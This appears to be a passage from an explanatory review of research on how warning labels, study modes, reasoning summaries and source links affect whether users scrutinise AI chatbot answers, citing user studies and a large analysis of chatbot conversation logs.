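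Elangovan and colleagues found that nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms from AI, but this did not necessarily change what they did. It is hard to tell how people would react over a longer period, because participants saw the labels for only a week and could earn up to $40 by giving feedback on them. The payment gave them a reason to read labels they might otherwise have ignored.

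The extension flagged 43.9% of replies in the second week, mostly for problems it classed as minor. Many labels repeated the same concern over several turns. Even when the researchers counted these repeats as one warning, there were 31 warnings for every 100 replies, which is a lot if people are to take each one seriously.

### What assistants offer in everyday use

Some of these ideas have reached ordinary chatbots as options. In July 2025, OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT, which takes people through a problem in steps instead of immediately giving them the answer. Chen and Gero mention it as a sign of interest in frictions that users can switch on and off. An optional mode avoids annoying people who don't want it, but people who are sure the AI is right have little reason to turn it on. Study Mode is also meant for learning how to solve problems, which is different from checking an answer.

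Many reasoning models also show a summary of their reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues tested GPT-5 summaries and found that they raised trust without improving scores. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with a fictional assistant, links to sources did help people judge answers, although most participants never opened one.

Chatbots have rarely supplied links in real conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot replies, each with the user's next message, from conversations up to October 2025. They focused on the roughly three quarters in which the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of these replies, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true share with links may be higher, because the saved conversations did not always include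 everything users saw on screen.

In 28.7% of cases, the user's next message questioned or disputed the reply. That is more scrutiny than the experiments on links might suggest, but the figure leaves out people who didn't write back. The records also don't show whether users opened sources or were right to object. Biswas and Lin found that when replies expressed uncertainty, users questioned them slightly more relative to disputing them. When people were looking for information and the reasoning was visible, they disputed replies more relative to questioning them. These correlations don't show that either feature caused the reaction.

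The messages that Biswas and Lin counted as questioning include "What is your source?" and "Are you sure?" Both take a few seconds to type, much less time than reading ten passages. But the reply comes from the same system that gave the answer, so unless it includes a source the user can open, the user only has more AI-written text to judge.
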